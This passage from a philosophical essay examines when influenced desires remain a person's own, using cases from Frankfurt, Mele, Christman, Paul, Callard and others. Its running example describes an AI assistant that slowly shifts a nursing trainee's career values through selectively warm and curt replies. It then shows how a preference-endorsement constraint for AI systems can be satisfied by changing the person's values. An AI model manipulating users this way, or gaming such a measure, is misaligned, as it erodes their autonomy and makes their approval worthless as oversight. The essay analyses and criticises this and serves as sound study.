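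Garnett raises a problem for anyone who says that the craving is not really Ruth's. If a man stays in a room because he is enjoying his book, his desire to read doesn't prevent him from leaving, so an ordinary desire is not a constraint. Philosophers who want to call the craving a constraint therefore place it outside the real Ruth. But then something external constrains the real Ruth, and they can no longer explain how one of her *own* desires makes her unfree, as they set out to do. Garnett concludes that we should separate the question of which desires are a person's own from the question of what makes her unfree. A test of influences can survive this separation, because we can blame a tobacco company for giving Ruth a desire she rejects without first deciding whether the desire takes away her freedom.

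The two accounts differ most clearly on Dana's case. By Frankfurt's standard, the wish to run is hers, and she even went to some trouble to get it. On Moran's account, she is in the same position as the man who paid a hypnotist to make him long for a run.

The answer may depend on how the app works, which neither of them discusses. Scanlon says that he and his wife both see better health as a reason to exercise, but that only she wants to, because she keeps thinking of it as a reason. An app could make Dana want to run in the same way, by reminding her each morning how well she slept after her last run. That desire would depend on something she considers a good reason, and Moran could accept it as her own. If the app instead relies on a streak that she can't bear to break, she may run even when she has a good reason not to, such as a sprained ankle.

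Scanlon thinks the origin of an attitude matters less than one might expect. He imagines a neuroscientist who stimulates a man's brain so that he briefly hates certain people. We learn nothing about the man from this, since anyone would react the same way. But if she changes him so that he is angry whenever those people do well, he has become a morally worse person, even if he disapproves of his own anger. Scanlon is asking when we may judge someone by an attitude, and he treats what makes it part of who the person is as a separate question. We can therefore agree with him about the hatred and still ask, with Moran, whether Dana's wish is fully her own.

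Agnes's love is an easy case for Frankfurt because her inability to justify it doesn't count against it. If she couldn't bring herself to abandon her brother, Frankfurt would see this as a necessity of her own will. Moran's verdict depends on what exactly she can't do. She may have no argument that her brother deserves her love but still be able to describe what he was like at nine, or why his jokes make her laugh. That could be enough for Moran, who doesn't ask for proof. It is less clear what Moran would say if nothing her brother did, however cruel, could change how she felt. Frankfurt could regard such a love as entirely hers, while Moran might think it had stopped being a response to her brother.

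Like Moran, Frankfurt would expect Joan to lose interest in Norwegian if she was learning it only to honor her family's past, because what she cares about no longer gives her a reason to continue. If she carries on, Frankfurt would ask whether she has come to care about Norwegian for its own sake, whereas Moran would ask what she now sees in it. She might answer that she has started to enjoy the novels. If she sees nothing in it and can't stop, Moran would count her as estranged from the aim.

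Frankfurt's texts are less clear about what happens to Joan's original decision. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt, in replying to Watson, described a decisive commitment as a decision made for a reason. That leaves open whether the commitment survives when the reason turns out to be false. On Scanlon's own account, adopting an aim gives Joan reasons to do what it requires only until she reconsiders it, and the cousin's discovery is a good occasion to do so.

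The staff discount and the handsome building could be new reasons that now sustain Ines's desire, as the novels sustain Joan's. But if they are only excuses, she would find others once the clinic moved to an uglier building and ended the discount.

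## Does endorsement count if the influence produced it?

Suppose Ines visits the clinic and finds that everything she believed about it is true. The work is skilled, nobody works on Saturdays, and the pay would cover her rent. She still wants the job for the reasons she gave before, and she is glad that she wants it. Frankfurt and Moran would both find little to object to in what she says.

But the assistant has changed her standards as well as her desire. When she started her training, she judged jobs mainly by what they did for patients and hardly thought about the hours. After a year of warm replies about salaries and short ones about hospices, pay and hours matter much more to her. When she asks herself whether the clinic job is worth wanting, she applies standards that the assistant helped to set, so her approval is poor evidence in the assistant's favor.

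The video feed's influence was easier to detect because Ines complained about it. If an influence changes both a person's desire and her view of that desire, she has no complaint to make.

### Frankfurt's answer

Frankfurt knew about this problem and didn't think it required him to change his theory. In the 1970s, Don Locke objected that a being who was part devil and part neurologist could give someone exactly the structure of desires that the theory requires. Frankfurt answered in "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), quoted in McKenna's *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012), that if a person identifies with what moves him to act, the causes of the action and of the identification are irrelevant to whether he acts freely and is responsible.

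Decades later, replying to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, Frankfurt went further. He accepted that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and said that this person would then be responsible for what he did with it. In Frankfurt's view, it makes no difference whether the causes are natural forces or another person's designs. He added only that the new desires must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind, or they would be "disruptive intruders". He wrote, "The fact that someone is a pig warrants treating him like a pig", but made an exception for someone who is a pig against his will.

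His reason is that nobody makes herself from nothing, so a ban on outside causes would disqualify everyone's attitudes. In the 2004 lectures, Frankfurt makes the same point against Aristotle, who thought people are responsible for their characters because their earlier choices helped produce them. Frankfurt replies that a person becomes responsible for her character by taking responsibility for it, which she does by identifying with some of her dispositions, whether or not she caused them.

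A man might spend his twenties making himself ruthless because he thinks it will help him in business, then renounce his ruthlessness at forty and struggle against it. Frankfurt would say that he is still responsible for having made himself ruthless, but not for the trait's continuing presence or for what it makes him do, since it now moves him against his will. Since a desire's history can't make it a person's own after he has rejected it, it would be odd if history could stop a desire he accepts from being his own.

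There is also a moral argument for Frankfurt's view. If Ines's flatmate tells her that she doesn't really want the clinic job, the flatmate is dismissing an adult's considered opinion about her own life. To justify that, the flatmate has to show what was wrong with this particular influence.

### Beth and Sally

Alfred Mele imagined two philosophers to show that some causes of a person's values are worse than others. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them.

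Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm and supposes her old life had grown stale without her noticing. She reflects carefully, finds her values fully support a life of philosophy, and embraces it wholeheartedly. Mele stipulates that Beth's reflection would always lead to the same conclusions as Ann's. Yet he thinks Ann does her work freely and Beth, to a significant extent, does not. Since the two women are now alike in every relevant respect, the difference must lie in their pasts.

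*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) recounts a later, more violent pair of cases from Mele. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had some reservations, which he freely set out to get rid of. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth, and seriously hurting someone was never an option for her. One night, a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's but leaves her memory alone. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbor she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him that afternoon.

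Many people who hold Chuck responsible for his killings will hesitate to hold Sally responsible for hers. Frankfurt's theory gives no reason to hesitate, because Sally has the desires she wants to have.

Beth is more useful than Sally for thinking about Ines, mainly because Beth has a mistaken theory about why she changed. Ines also explains her change of plan, saying she got tired of worrying about rent, which is sensible and may well be partly true. Reflective people tend to look for an explanation when they change, and if they can't see the real cause, they will usually find another.

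But the brainwashers changed Beth all at once and gave her no chance to resist. Ines read all of the assistant's replies and could have argued with them or deleted the app. Mele doesn't think every hidden influence matters. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) describes his example of Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. Carl has a few urges a day, all resistible, and sometimes gives in. Someone then flashes subliminal messages at him that add about one urge a day, and he gives in to about 5 percent of the added urges. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a particular snack depends on whether the messages caused the urge.

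Ines's case falls somewhere between Carl's and Beth's. The assistant didn't erase anything, but it affected a plan for her whole working life. She could see each reply but not the pattern across them.

### Which histories are acceptable?

Anyone who sides with Mele has to say what was wrong with Beth's history. A historical condition requires that a desire was acquired in an acceptable way, whatever the person now thinks of it. Mele's condition is negative, because it only rules out certain histories. Roughly, a person does not act freely if she can't shed the values she acts on and acquired them by coercive means that bypassed her ability to assess, endorse and sustain her values. A value is unsheddable if she can't get rid of it at the time, as most parents couldn't decide this afternoon to stop caring about their children.

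John Christman's condition gives the person herself a larger part. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he asked whether she resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted if she had been paying attention to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he replaced resistance with alienation. In this later version, a desire or value is a person's own if it meets three requirements:

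1. She is competent, which means that she can reason adequately, form intentions and control herself.
2. If she reflected on the desire in the light of how it arose, she would not feel alienated from it.
3. That result would not depend on anything that distorts her reflection, such as terror, drugs or an upbringing that left her unable to question what she was taught.

A person who is alienated from a desire does more than dislike it. She feels she can't go on treating it as part of her life, and she wants to disown it.

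Christman's condition explains fairly well why the grandmother's influence differs from the assistant's. Ines knows how she came to want hospice work, and knowing this makes her fonder of it, but she doesn't know how she came to want the clinic job. If she found out, she might feel tricked, and in that case the desire was not fully hers even while she was content with it.

She might also be untroubled by the story, since her reaction will depend on her present values, which the assistant helped to form. Suppose Beth learns that the dean had her brainwashed. She may be horrified, or she may condemn the dean but say that she has never enjoyed her work so much. If she has the second reaction, Christman's verdict depends on whether the brainwashing distorted her reflection. If we say that it did, because it removed every value she might have used to object, then we are condemning the brainwashing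 directly and her lack of alienation no longer matters. If we say that it didn't, then her new values are her own and we haven't answered Mele's objection.

The condition can also be too strict. A man who has loved opera for thirty years may feel sick on remembering that he first went to impress a colleague, and he may stop going for a while. It would be hasty to conclude that his love of opera was never his own. Christman asks for sustained reflection under a variety of conditions, so a passing embarrassment would probably not count against it.

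*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) criticizes both Frankfurt's theory and the procedural theories of Dworkin, Christman and Mele for treating autonomy as a metaphysical matter. It argues that autonomy is a practical status that people claim, dispute and settle with one another. If that is right, we should ask what entitles the flatmate to challenge Ines's decision and what Ines owes her in reply. But the flatmate would surely want to mention how the assistant behaved, so the history would still matter as evidence.

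### Taking ownership afterwards

Fischer and Mark Ravizza require a positive kind of history. In their view, a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism she has made her own, such as her ordinary practical reasoning. According to Cyr's *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, making a mechanism her own requires her to see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world and as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. She must also base these beliefs appropriately on her evidence.

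In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) apply this to Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly gives her opposing preferences, in which her higher-order and first-order desires agree. Fischer and Ravizza think Mary isn't responsible at first for acting on her new views, but that she might become responsible later, perhaps by finding out about the surgery and accepting its results.

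This means that a bad beginning need not spoil a desire forever, which Frankfurt's theory and Mele's both tend to miss. If Ines learns what the assistant did, spends some time reconsidering the hospice and then chooses the clinic, most of us would say that the choice is hers. Her approval counts for more after the discovery than before it, even if her feelings about the job are the same.

But the theory is vague about ordinary influences. When Bratman asked Fischer and Ravizza how to tell one mechanism from another, they admitted that they had no worked-out theory and relied on the intuitive contrast between ordinary reasoning and reasoning whose crucial inputs were implanted directly. Ines's reasoning is ordinary in most respects. Nobody implanted anything, but many of its inputs came from a source that consistently favored one side, as they could have from a biased older colleague over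 a year of lunches.

### Sour grapes

A person's approval can also lose its value as evidence when nobody has interfered with her mind. Robert Kane's objection to Frankfurt, which McKenna quotes, uses a case close to this, *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members do whatever they want because their upbringing has conditioned them to want only what they can have. They are wholehearted and satisfied, and the founder calls the community "the freest place on earth".

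Jon Elster explained how something similar can happen without a founder. *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. A person's preferences adjust to what is available without her noticing, which spares her some frustration. He contrasts it with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains himself to want only what he can get.

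Adaptation is easy to mistake for learning. Someone who moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city may have discovered what is good about it, or may only have adjusted to living there. Elster suggests looking at what happens when the circumstances change back. If the person returns to the country and soon prefers that again, they were probably adjusting to wherever they lived.

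In *Freedom as Satisfaction*, Rostbøll (2004) raises the same worry about Frankfurt's later theory. A person who has no interest in changing her desires may be satisfied because she could not do otherwise. Rostbøll concludes that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but is not sufficient, and that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

Suppose that hospice jobs are scarce and badly paid where Ines lives, and that the assistant's short replies made them seem even scarcer. Losing interest in them would have saved her from disappointment. Now suppose a nearby hospice advertised a post at a decent salary. If her old wish came back within the week, she had probably only stopped hoping, not changed her mind about what was worth doing. If it didn't come back, she may have learned something about herself, or the change may have gone deeper than lost hope.

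People are sometimes better off when their preferences adapt to their prospects. A sixteen-year-old boy who fails his fourth trial for a football club and finds he doesn't much mind is luckier than one who minds for the rest of his life. His preference has adapted, but nobody has wronged him. We have more reason to complain when someone has needlessly narrowed a person's options, or made them look narrower than they are, and that person's contentment then protects whoever did it.

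### Would an ordinary upbringing pass?

Children acquire most of their first values before they can assess them. A strict historical condition could therefore disqualify nearly everyone, as Frankfurt warned.

McKenna illustrates the difficulty with two versions of Ann. The first was often tempted by parties and love affairs as a student and worked hard to put philosophy first. The second, a "value-sponge", is the daughter of two obsessive professors and absorbed their values without questioning them. Nobody coerced or brainwashed her, so she satisfies a negative condition like Mele's, although she did no more than Beth to form her own values.

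It would still seem wrong to brainwash the second Ann into caring about something else. McKenna suggests this is because she would lose the opportunity to shape her own values, even if she had never used it. This leads to a modest condition. The person must have had an opportunity to form her own outlook, and nobody must have given her unsheddable values by bypassing her ability to assess them. McKenna finds this condition extremely appealing but sees a problem. It isn't clear how many people have such an opportunity, and those who do may know very little when they use it. For example, a girl who settles her view of the world at fifteen is choosing among the four or five views she has met.

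McKenna has another example that supports Frankfurt. A god instantly creates Suzie Instant, a healthy thirty-year-old woman with a full set of values and false memories of a childhood. The same god creates Suzie Normal as an embryo and lets her grow up in the usual way, and at thirty she is exactly like Suzie Instant. If Suzie Normal is responsible for what she does next, it seems arbitrary to say that Suzie Instant isn't, just because she was created all at once. If history doesn't matter for Suzie Instant, perhaps it doesn't matter for Beth either.

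Cyr reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to gods. Every responsible person must have performed a first responsible action, perhaps as a child who knowingly hurt a friend. She had exercised no control over the character she acted from, because responsibly shaping it would itself have been an earlier responsible action. If she could be responsible anyway, Cyr argues, so can Beth, who is no worse off in this respect. Cyr thinks this kind of luck can make people less responsible, but not that it excuses them altogether.

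Incompatibilists use the same comparisons to argue that nobody is responsible. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* summarizes a well-known series of cases by Derk Pereboom, in which Professor Plum kills a woman for selfish reasons. In the first case, scientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they program him in advance. In the third, rigorous training at home and in his community makes him selfish when he is too young to resist. In the fourth, he has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom begins with the first case and argues that nothing relevant changes between the cases, so Plum isn't responsible in any of them. McKenna begins with the last case and argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible. If nothing relevant changes, she should also be undecided when scientists control him.

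These arguments make it hard to believe that a person must have authored her values to be responsible for acting on them, but they don't show that all histories are equally good. A two-year-old has to get her values from somewhere, and parents who teach her to share are not overriding any settled view of hers. Beth already had a settled view, and the dean removed it because it was inconvenient to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the intuition that someone whose education deprived her of the ability to question her own attitudes would be governed by her programmers. Most parents influence their children a great deal without taking away that ability. So an ordinary upbringing can satisfy a historical condition if the condition requires that the influence left the person able to question it, not that she chose it.

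### Responsible and wronged

Nearly all of these examples are about whether a manipulated person deserves blame, whereas a test of influences is meant to determine whether it was acceptable to influence her in that way. The two questions are easy to confuse because the same facts make us uneasy both about blaming her and about how she was influenced.

Nomy Arpaly holds that the dean wronged Beth by robbing her of the character she had made for herself, but that it doesn't follow that Beth isn't responsible for what she does with the new one. McKenna uses this to explain why people find Frankfurt's verdict so hard to accept. They may think that if they call Beth responsible, they are failing to recognize what the dean did to her. De Marco and Cyr report a related suggestion by Fischer, that our reactions to such cases track the victim's autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without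 being autonomous.

McKenna also suggests that if Beth cunningly cheated you out of some money, you could reasonably resent her even if you knew she had been manipulated. She understands what she is doing and can reason about it as well as Ann can. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends the same view with a case in which the brainwashers turn Beth into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. If she injures someone out of malice, she has treated her own desire as a better reason than the victim's wellbeing. Her ill will is real, whoever put it there, and Talbert thinks blame is a reasonable response to it.

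This is quite persuasive for a Beth who goes on living with her new values. It is harder to accept for Sally, who had been kind all her life until the night before. Mele imagines reversing such a manipulation immediately after the crime. It would feel wrong to punish the gentle woman who came back. McKenna answers that there may be no point in blaming her now, although she was blameworthy at the time. That may be so, but his answer sounds like one given only to protect a theory.

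Whatever we decide about Sally, an influence can be unacceptable even if the person is responsible for acting on it, and acceptable even if he isn't. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive gambling. Suppose a patient knows this, weighs the risk carefully and takes the drug because he can hardly walk without it. If he then gambles away his savings, we may well excuse him, but his doctor did nothing unacceptable.

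Ines may be in the opposite position. If she has promised a friend that they will apply to the hospice together and then backs out, she can't excuse herself by saying that an app made her want something else, because she is an adult who decided for reasons she accepts. But she can apologize to the friend and still have a complaint against the company that built the assistant. Frankfurt's view of responsibility could be correct and still give the company no defense.

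Ines could have a complaint against the company even if nobody there wanted nurses to work in cosmetic clinics. De Marco and Cyr distinguish theories on which the problem with manipulation is the manipulator's will from theories on which the problem is that the person's own abilities are bypassed. In their test case, a strange electromagnetic storm transforms Natalie in her sleep just as the psychologists transformed Sally. If we excuse Natalie too, the manipulator can't be what matters for responsibility. Whether anybody was involved does make some difference to whether the influence is acceptable, since a storm doesn't wrong people. But a company can be at fault without intending the result, as a council can be at fault for a hole in the road. The assistant's warmth gave Ines an incentive to think about one kind of job but no information about either kind, and the company could have checked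 for this.

Her present contentment doesn't answer that complaint. It might affect what the company owes her, because a person who is happy with a result has lost less than one who is miserable. She might even forgive the company, but she can only forgive something she knows about, and at the moment she thinks nothing happened.

### Could she still change her reasons?

Moran's account seems to handle this problem better than Frankfurt's, because its test is whether Ines's desire would lapse if she gave up her reasons for it. Desires produced by crude manipulation often fail this test, such as the longing for a morning run that the hypnotist induced.

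A more skillful manipulator would also change the person's reasons, as happens to Mary. Fischer and Ravizza stipulate that her new opposition to abortion is responsive to reasons, so she would change her mind if she came to recognize a good reason to support it. She can avow her view, defend it in an argument and give it up if she loses, so it would pass the test we derived from Moran. Fischer and Ravizza still think it isn't hers, because she became connected to her reasons in the wrong way.

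Bratman doubts this. He imagines a surgeon giving him a new set of desires that is strongly responsive to reasons, and says that we can criticize the surgeon without denying that the result is a responsible agent. He adds that the answer may depend on what reasons are. If a person's reasons come from her own ends, a manipulator who replaces her ends also replaces her reasons, and her responsiveness shows very little. If some things are worth doing whatever she wants, being able to respond to them gives her a way to correct what the surgeon did. Fischer and Ravizza reply that even a connection to objective reasons isn't enough if manipulation produced it.

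We can give Ines a harder test. When she visited the clinic, she checked whether her desire depended on certain facts, such as the hours and the pay, but not whether she could still change her mind about how much hours and pay should matter. To find out, she would have to take seriously the considerations that the assistant discouraged. She could spend a week on a hospice ward, without consulting the assistant in the evenings, and talk to nurses who have worked in both places.

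She might come back wanting to work there after all. Or she might find the work as admirable as she once did and still decide, a little sadly, that she needs the money. In either case she can revise her reasons, and we would have much less cause to say that the assistant is deciding for her. We should worry more if nothing on the ward mattered to her, and even a patient's gratitude struck her as depressing. Even then we couldn't be sure the assistant was responsible, because people also lose interest in things they once loved for other reasons.

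Mele made Ann and Beth alike, so Beth can revise her values exactly as well as Ann can, and this harder test, like any test of their present abilities, must give both women the same result. If Ann passes, Beth passes too, and the dean's interference goes undetected. If neither can give up philosophy, both fail, although Ann may have spent years freely building her devotion to it. We can learn whether a person still has some control over a desire by asking whether she could revise her reasons, but to judge whether someone treated her acceptably in giving her that desire, we have to look at what they did.

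The ability to revise is also of little use to someone who sees no reason to use it. Beth has no reason to re-examine her enthusiasm for philosophy, because she believes she simply grew tired of her old life. Similarly, Ines believes she changed her plans because of the rent.

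## Whose endorsement counts when a person changes?

People have children, fall ill, move abroad or get older, and afterwards they judge their lives by different standards. Most changes in what people want happen this way, without brainwashing or a biased app. Suppose Ines had never installed the assistant and had come to prefer the clinic after a year of night shifts and unpaid bills. Her earlier and later opinions of the clinic would still conflict, but a historical condition would give us no reason to discount either, because nobody had treated her badly. If the test is whether Ines endorses the change, we have to decide whether her earlier or later opinion counts.

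### Four combinations

A person can approve or disapprove of a change before it happens, and approve or disapprove of it afterwards.

| Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | A shy man joins a debating club to become more outspoken, and he is glad when he does |
| Approves | Disapproves | A young lawyer sets out to become tougher, succeeds, and at forty wishes her clients' troubles still upset her |
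| Disapproves | Approves | A student despises her parents' quiet life, but twenty years later she cares about gardens and good schools and is content |
| Disapproves | Disapproves | A man nursing his sick wife dreads becoming bitter, becomes bitter, and hates it |

The shy man and the bitter husband are easy cases because each gives the same answer before and after he changes. Matching answers don't prove that a change was good. A bully may set out to become more frightening and be pleased with his progress, but we object to the values he held both before and after the change.

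The lawyer's case is harder. Her later opinion seems to deserve more weight, since she now knows what being tough is like and at twenty-five she was guessing. But her regret may have causes other than this knowledge. She has paid off her debts and may have forgotten why she once needed to be tough.

The student's case is the hardest, because maturing can look the same as abandoning one's principles. Imagine a customs officer who found bribes disgusting at twenty-five. At fifty he takes them and thinks his earlier disgust was naive. Like the student, he would have disapproved of the change beforehand and approves of it now. If we always trust the later opinion, we have to accept the officer's, but if we always trust the earlier one, the student can never discover that she was wrong about her parents. Ines's change of mind about the clinic follows the same pattern.

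### When the experience changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences leave nobody in a neutral position to judge them. In her book, quoted in Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015), Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience. Paul calls it personally transformative if it changes the person's point of view enough to substantially revise her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which can be both.

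A man deciding whether to have a child values travel, quiet and sleep, but in five years he may care about all three far less than about his daughter. If he decides by his present preferences, he is judging an experience he can't yet imagine by standards he may soon give up. He could instead decide by the preferences he would have as a father, but he doesn't share those now and would acquire them only by having the child. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational choice should rest only on the preferences a person has beforehand.

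He could ask other parents, but their answers don't show whether the choice is good by the standards he has now, as the podcast Mindscape points out in introducing an interview with Paul. Most parents may say they are glad, but being glad is one of the effects he is wondering about. If every nurse at the clinic loves working there, Ines learns that she would probably come to love it too, but not whether she should want to become like them. A company's contented users likewise don't show whether its influence on them was good by the standards they had before.

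Paul's argument applies fully only to changes in a person's core preferences, and even those usually leave many of the person's values unchanged. The customs officer may still believe that officials should treat people fairly. If so, we can criticize him by a standard he accepted at twenty-five and still accepts, without deciding whether his younger or present self is the better judge. The student's parents were not unfair to anyone, and she may find that her contempt for gardens is the only view she held at twenty that counts against her present life.

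### Working towards a value

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people often work at changing. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book explains that philosophers who write about transformative choices usually assume instead that a person makes a single decision to be changed, and the change then unfolds on its own. Future parents, for example, imagine having children, spend time with other people's, and try to find out what parenthood involves, rather than stepping off a cliff, as Thomason's review puts it. Their decision to go ahead is one step in a longer process, with fits and starts.

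Callard calls this kind of work aspiration. Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory* describes one example, a person who decides to learn to appreciate classical music without having had much interest in it. She can't yet hear what is good about a string quartet, so appreciation can't fully explain why she keeps listening. She also isn't listening only to impress her friends, because then she could stop once they were impressed. Callard says the listener acts on a "proleptic" reason, which the Portobello Bookshop's description of *Aspiration* explains as an admittedly defective version of a reason she expects to grasp later.

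Ines's interest in hospice work was an aspiration in this sense. On her first placement she could sit with a dying patient only by copying the older nurses, and she knew they saw something in those hours that she didn't. She never tried to become someone who cared about cosmetic treatments. If we follow Callard, we can ask whether the later Ines recognizes her new value as what the earlier Ines was trying to understand, instead of weighing her earlier opinion against her later one. She could say yes if she had become a contented hospice nurse, but as a contented clinic nurse she would have to say that she had come to value something else.

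Ending up with values one didn't aspire to is not a fault, however. A man who becomes a father by accident may come to love his son without working at it, and the student never aspired to like gardens. An aspirant can also be easy to exploit. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become your future self*, Callard writes that aspirants are "characteristically needy people" because they see that their own conceptions of value are insufficient. Suppose a man who wants to appreciate wine asks a merchant to teach him, and the merchant teaches him to prefer the bottles with the largest markup. The man knew his taste was poor, and he is delighted with the result. Aspiration explains how a person can endorse a change that she doesn't yet understand, but she still has to trust someone, and that trust may be misplaced.

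*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of the book, argues that Callard's aspirants have no desire to do the things they pursue, only an intellectual respect for them. That doesn't seem to describe Ines, who was moved by her grandmother's nurses before she understood them. The objection is mainly to Callard's theory of reasons, and it doesn't refute the observation that people often work towards values they only partly grasp.

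### Asking a better-informed self

If neither of her actual selves is a neutral judge, Ines could appeal to an imaginary self who knows more. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by crazy88, explains how philosophers arrived at this idea. A man might want to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. What he would want if he knew the facts seems a better guide to what is good for him. But a man who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, and a fully informed version of him would not want to, because he would already know them. The informed self therefore has to act as an adviser and consider what the ordinary self should want. In 1986 Peter Railton defined a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no mistakes in reasoning.

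David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) proposes something similar for values in general. It holds that a thing is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it, so his theory closely resembles Frankfurt's, with better information added. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) reports that Lewis supported the theory by appealing to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires more as they succeed.

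David Enoch doubts that anyone who bases a person's good on her desires can justify consulting the adviser instead of the person. We change the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Sobel replies that the adviser can be right or wrong about what each option would really be like. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, we might have her rinse her mouth between flavors and vary the order in which she tries them, without supposing that there is a flavor she ought to like.

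Connie Rosati bases an objection on a difference between choosing a job or marriage and choosing an ice cream flavor. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's paper, choosing licorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone who has to choose between being attentive to other people's feelings and being stubbornly blind to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to become both kinds of person. She would then have no character of her own on which to base a preference between them.

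Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) had already called the whole approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of that paper, distinguishes two ways the adviser might get her experience. One is to live through each life in turn and remember them all, but then what she learned first would affect how she experienced the rest. If Ines's adviser spent ten years with the dying and then ten years at the clinic, the clinic's patients might seem to her to be worrying about nothing. In the reverse order, she might find the hospice unbearable after the calm of the clinic. The two advisers would know the same facts about both jobs but could give opposite advice.

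The alternative is to give the adviser amnesia after each life and restore her memories at the end. But she would then look back with a different mind from those of the people who lived those lives, and might misjudge what the lives were like. Sobel also suspects that the process could drive her insane, or that after experiencing perfection she would think the ordinary person better off dead. And there would still be more than one adviser, since the trainee who admired the hospice and the trainee who prefers the clinic would each have a fully informed version.

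Several replies point out that an adviser needn't be perfect to be useful. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis is discussed in *Against utilitarianism*, says that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating many versions of a person, developed from different starting points, and letting them vote and bargain. It offers this as a way to learn what is good for someone, not as a definition. One commenter asks why a vote should settle disagreements within a person when we don't think it settles them between people. In another comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that a self who had become a heroin addict would think heroin a great idea, but he denies that this is any reason to supply it. The adviser should know how each possible self would feel, but she shouldn't count every feeling as a reason. We then have to decide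 which feelings count, although we wanted the adviser to do that for us.

Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be too unlike the person. Suppose a man constantly tells his friends about their faults. His adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, but the man himself has none. He may care as little about what she wants for him as someone who hates chocolate cares about a chocolate lover's recommendation of chocolate pie. Norlin treats this as an empirical matter, since some people might well care what their adviser wanted. Norlin also suggests that Rosati could accept a more modest adviser, who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing.

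A modest adviser would help Ines as long as her two selves disagree about facts. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, explains when they would still disagree once they knew the facts. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A bachelor may want to be married only if he will still want it once he is, so if he learns that he won't, he loses the desire. Ideals don't have this condition, so someone who wants to be honest wants to be honest even in a future in which she has stopped caring about it. If Ines wanted hospice work because she expected to enjoy it, news that she would soon prefer the clinic should change her mind. If she thought that dying people deserve good nurses and that she should be one of them, the same news would alarm her without changing her mind.

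### Scoring a life by its final preferences

*Constructive Alignment* gives a mathematical version of the endorsement test, for AI systems that affect what people want. The model runs in steps from 0 to a final step T. At each step the person has certain preferences, written θ, and certain beliefs. The system acts, the world changes, and so may she. The whole sequence is a trajectory, τ. The system tries to increase her well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within several constraints. The one for reflective endorsement is:

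D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D is the person's dissatisfaction with the trajectory when she judges it by her final preferences, θ_T. It is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The number ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

Suppose a system could follow either of two policies with Ines. Policy A leaves her values as they are and leads to the hospice. Policy B changes her values and leads to the clinic. These are invented scores out of ten:

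| Who judges | Hospice (policy A) | Clinic (policy B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ines with her original values | 7 | 4 |
| Ines with the values policy B gives her | 3 | 9 |

Under policy A, Ines ends up in the hospice and prefers it to the clinic by 7 to 4. Under policy B, she ends up in the clinic and prefers it to the hospice by 9 to 3. She wouldn't want to swap in either case, so both policies satisfy the constraint, however low the tolerance. The constraint only passes or fails a policy, but we could turn it into a ranking by giving each policy the score that its own final Ines would give it. Policy B would then win by 9 to 7, even though her original values favored policy A by 7 to 4. Any further change that raised the 9 to a 10 would also raise policy B's score, whether it improved her job or made her easier to please.

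Bykvist defends a rule of this form. In one of his examples, a philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist would let each possible self judge only the life it leads, which in Ines's table means comparing the 7 with the 9. His reason is that a life's value for a person depends on how she feels about it while she is living it. If Ines becomes a happy clinic nurse, the distaste she would have felt for that life as a hospice nurse doesn't make it any worse.

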